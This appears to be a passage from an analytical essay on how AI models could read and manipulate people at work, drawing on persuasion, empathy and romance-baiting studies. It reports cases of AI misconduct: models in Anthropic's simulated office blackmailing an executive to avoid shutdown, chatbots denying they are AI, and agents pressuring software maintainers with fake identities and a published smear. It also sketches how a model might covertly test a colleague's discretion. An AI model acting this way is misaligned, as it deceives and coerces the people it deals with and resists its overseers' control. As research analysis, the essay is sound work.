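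The whole gap could arise because typing is slower than speaking. Suppose people speak at 150 words a minute and type at 40. Then 166 spoken words take 66 seconds and 48 typed words take 72, so the two groups would have spent about the same time on each answer. A fairer test would have people type to a human interviewer or speak to a chatbot.

Shorter answers leave a model with less to interpret. But neither the chatbot nor the human interviewers could ask follow-up questions, because the researchers wanted every interview to be the same. A chatbot that could ask "What happened next?" might get fuller answers. The covert assessor in the personality experiments chose what to talk about, and so learned more about people than an ordinary assistant did.

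### Confiding and testing

A model could copy the insider's test of discretion by sending Omar harmless news and then searching the company's mail and chat for it. The search would find every written leak, even one between two people the insider has never met.

But people pass on a lot of gossip aloud, and a model would miss that. In the earlier example, the insider heard about half of the leaks, and five tests without one reduced the chance that Omar was indiscreet from 30% to 9%. Suppose the model sees only one leak in five, because the other four are spoken. Each test then exposes an indiscreet colleague, who repeats half of what he hears, with a chance of one in ten, and after five tests without a leak the chance that Omar is indiscreet is

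0.3 × 0.9⁵ / (0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7) ≈ 20%

The model would need about 14 tests to learn as much as the insider learned from five, and Omar might start to wonder why he was hearing so many secrets.

The model also needs something to confide. The insider could mention her flat-hunting, but an office assistant that everyone knows is a program has no personal news like that to share. It could pass on something it had read in a colleague's mail, but Omar would learn that it doesn't keep secrets. It could also pretend to be a person, which is easier on a dating site than in an office, where Omar can go to the person's desk or call them.

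### Sounding sympathetic

People generally rate sympathetic messages written by a language model above those written by humans, as long as they don't know which is which. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews of this research. Models were rated higher in all 19 comparisons in the first review and in 13 of 15 studies in the second. The average lead in the first review was 0.54 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen reply from a model would be rated above a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

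To find out what the models were doing right, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people looking for support, written by three models and by people with a background in psychology, and labelled the tactics in each reply. The models nearly always used the same few tactics in much the same order. They restated the problem and told the person that their feelings were understandable, then gave advice and information. The team's template for this sequence fitted between 83% and 90% of the models' replies and covered most of the text in them. In a second sample, with newer models, it fitted between 60% and 83%.

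The models in the first sample never shared an experience of their own and rarely asked a question. The trained writers shared an experience in 17% of their replies, and ordinary Reddit users in the second sample did so in 68% of theirs. Sharing experiences and asking questions are two of the main ways an insider builds a relationship, so a reply can be rated highly for empathy and still leave the two sides knowing no more about each other than before. The models' behavior depends partly on their instructions, since the chatbots that Zhan and colleagues built asked plenty of questions.

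Raters in such studies usually judge a single reply, but a colleague whose bad days always drew the same formulaic reply from the same sender would probably notice the pattern.

The advantage also shrinks or disappears when people know that an AI wrote the message. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, summarise earlier work in which people felt less heard and supported after learning this. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people may find the sympathy less credible because they don't think an AI has feelings. Staff always know that their company's own assistant is an AI, so they may find it useful and polite without feeling that somebody is on their side.

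An experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests another reason to be cautious about warm messages. They asked 968 Americans to comfort a chatbot that was playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. A language model scored how empathetic the messages were, and people who described themselves as empathetic did not score higher than others. About 22% of what participants wrote was of a kind that guides to empathy advise against, such as unsolicited advice. But scores reliably improved for 22% of participants who got feedback from an AI coach between conversations, compared with 3% of those who got no feedback.

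An email's clumsy or graceful tone is poor evidence of whether a colleague cares. People who relied on tone to decide whom to trust in writing were already making mistakes before language models, and now anyone can have a model improve their tone.

### A week with a stranger

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages with two partners for seven days. The participants thought both partners were people, but one was a language model that imitated the way humans text. At the end, they reported significantly more trust in the model than in the human. They were also more likely to comply with the model's request (46%) than with the human's (18%).

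If those percentages refer to all 22 participants, about ten people complied with the model and four with the human. That gap could be due to chance, depending on how many people complied with both. The evidence on trust is stronger, but it also depends on how good the human partners were, because a tired or half-hearted partner would be easy to outperform.

The study was about romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks or months befriending someone online before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them trafficking victims forced to do the work. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust, largely from scripts. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money. The week-long experiment tested only the befriending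 stage, so it doesn't show that a model could persuade anyone to hand over their savings.

The interviews also show how these groups find people who are easy to exploit. One former worker described having to learn a target's job, family background, daily routine and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. The groups looked for people with money who were lonely or eager for company. They found these people by contacting many strangers, asking questions and dropping the unpromising ones, rather than by inferring loneliness from an archive of writing.

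Gressel and colleagues found that models often fail to disclose that they are machines, though disclosure would presumably protect people by making them less trusting. The commercial models they tested would pose as humans and denied being AI when asked. Filters for harmful text detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, because a friendly chat contains nothing harmful.

An office offers fewer opportunities for this kind of deception. The victims of romance-baiting had never met their new friend and shared no colleagues who could say the friend didn't exist. An employee who gets a warm message from somebody in the Leeds branch can look the person up. The nearest equivalent at work is an outside contact whom nobody has met, such as a recruiter or a supplier.

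### Does knowing the person help?

A model that infers someone's traits from their writing could choose the arguments most likely to persuade them. This is the main reason to worry about such inferences, but the evidence that they make persuasion more effective is mixed.

The best-known positive result comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which people debated either a human or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had these details. But the participants had supplied the details themselves. A model that had to guess them from someone's messages would sometimes guess wrong and tailor its arguments to traits the person didn't have.

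Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested single political messages instead of debates. GPT-4 tailored some of the messages to the individual reader, but these were not clearly more persuasive than the untailored ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also led by Hackenburg, tested conversations and again found that personalising added little, while filling the conversation with information was more persuasive. So the difference between debates and single messages can't fully explain why Salvi and colleagues got a different result.

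A simple calculation shows why tailoring might add so little. Suppose a model can choose between several arguments that are equally persuasive on average, but each works better on some people than on others. Let σ be the standard deviation of an argument's effect from one person to the next, and r the correlation between the effect that the model predicts and the real one. If the effects follow bell curves and are unrelated across arguments, choosing the argument with the best prediction gains

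r × σ × m

on average. Here m is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve tends to lie above the middle, which is 0.56 standard deviations for two arguments and 1.16 for five. With σ at 3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement and r at 0.3, tailoring adds half a point with two arguments to choose from and one point with five. Even a model that could predict each person's reaction perfectly would gain only 1.7 points with two arguments.

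Knowing the person matters much more when the same message affects people very differently. Most voters respond in a similar way to a good argument about pensions, but an offer to pay off someone's debts means a lot to a person who owes money and nothing to anyone else. The political experiments are therefore weak evidence about how useful personal knowledge would be for bribery or blackmail.

### Beating expert persuaders

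*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can persuade people by text. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap, on a 100-point scale. They then chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

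| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions | How much further AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours each, and could earn bonuses for doing well. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved by only one point, which could be due to chance.

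The paper's main text doesn't mention giving the AI any personal information about the people it talked to. The models had instructions to supply plenty of relevant information, and they did. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

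The volume of information therefore explains the AI's success better than any insight into the listener does. People also felt less understood by the slowed-down AI and enjoyed the conversation less, but the drop in how strong they found its arguments was nearly twice as large. The information wasn't always correct. On average, some models made more accurate claims than the humans, while others were much less accurate.

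Some of this advantage would carry over to an office. The recipient of an email can't see how long it took to write, and a model could send a carefully documented request in seconds. But participants were paid to read the AI's long replies, while someone who gets 300 words from a colleague about an access request may read only the first two lines.

The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again in September 2026, about five to ten months after most of the conversations, it had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The drop wouldn't matter to someone who needs one signature today, but someone who needs an accomplice to keep quiet until next year would have to keep persuading the accomplice.

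The fourth experiment tested whether a conversation could get people to act, rather than change their minds. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about three times as much extra money as the fundraisers did, although the fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for that charity for years. But giving away a pound to help children is legal, cheap and pleasant. The experiment doesn't show how much harder it would be to persuade people to let someone into a restricted system, which is none of these.

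All of the conversations were between strangers. The paper acknowledges that an AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, as an insider would be. If Ruth's friend of ten years tells her that the new policy is a mistake, she may not need 37 facts to be persuaded. Testing this would require recruiting pairs of colleagues or friends and having one of them compete with the model to persuade the other.

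### Blackmail in a simulated office

Blackmail depends on personal knowledge more than political persuasion does, because a threat to reveal an affair only works on someone who is having one. In a test Anthropic described in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the model learned from a fictional firm's email that an executive was planning to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose him unless he changed his plans.

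The experimenters had planted the affair in the email in plain text, close to the news of the shutdown, so the model only had to read the two facts and see how one could affect the other. It didn't need to understand the executive as a person. That is still worrying, because it takes no unusual ability. But the experiment doesn't show that a model could infer an affair from a changed lunch routine, or tell a real affair from a running joke.

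Blackmail also works only if the victim gives in, and there is reason to think many real victims wouldn't. Someone blackmailed by an office AI assistant can ask the IT department to switch it off, whereas someone blackmailed by a colleague may fear retaliation for reporting it. The assistant's victim also has a reason to report it quickly, because it can read his mail until it is switched off. He might still give in if he panicked or believed the model had arranged for the secret to get out anyway. As with any other improper approach, the model would have to weigh its chance of success against the consequences of a single report.

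### Two maintainers under pressure

Two cases from 2026 involved real software maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept into a program shared by many users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in one case an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused.

A request from one unknown account is easy to ignore, but fake identities can make several people seem to support it. That makes it harder to turn down, especially for somebody who feels responsible to a program's users. The tactic is also easy to try in shared software projects, because the people who work on them often know each other only by their usernames. In a company, employees could check the names against the staff directory.

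The other maintainer was Scott Shambaugh, who works on matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. He says he rejected a change proposed by an AI agent, which then published an article attacking him. The agent had looked into his past work, and it accused him of blocking the change for selfish reasons, such as feeling threatened by AI.

The agent tried in public to work out why Shambaugh had said no, as an insider might do privately with a colleague. It used a written record of his decisions to explain his character. But a maintainer can reject a change for many reasons, including the project's rules, and the agent chose the one that suited its complaint. An article like this can damage someone's reputation even if its guess about his motives is wrong, so a model can put pressure on people without reading them accurately. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of this the agent's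 human operator had encouraged.

The article didn't get the change accepted. Shambaugh wrote about the incident, and the attack became better known than the code. The agent seems to have predicted his reaction wrongly or not at all. Someone who had worked with him might have known that he would respond publicly.

We can learn little from either case about how often such pressure works. Refusals like these become known because the target complains or an investigator notices. A maintainer who believed the fake identities would probably have accepted the request and thought no more about it, and one who gave in to a threat would have had good reason to keep quiet.
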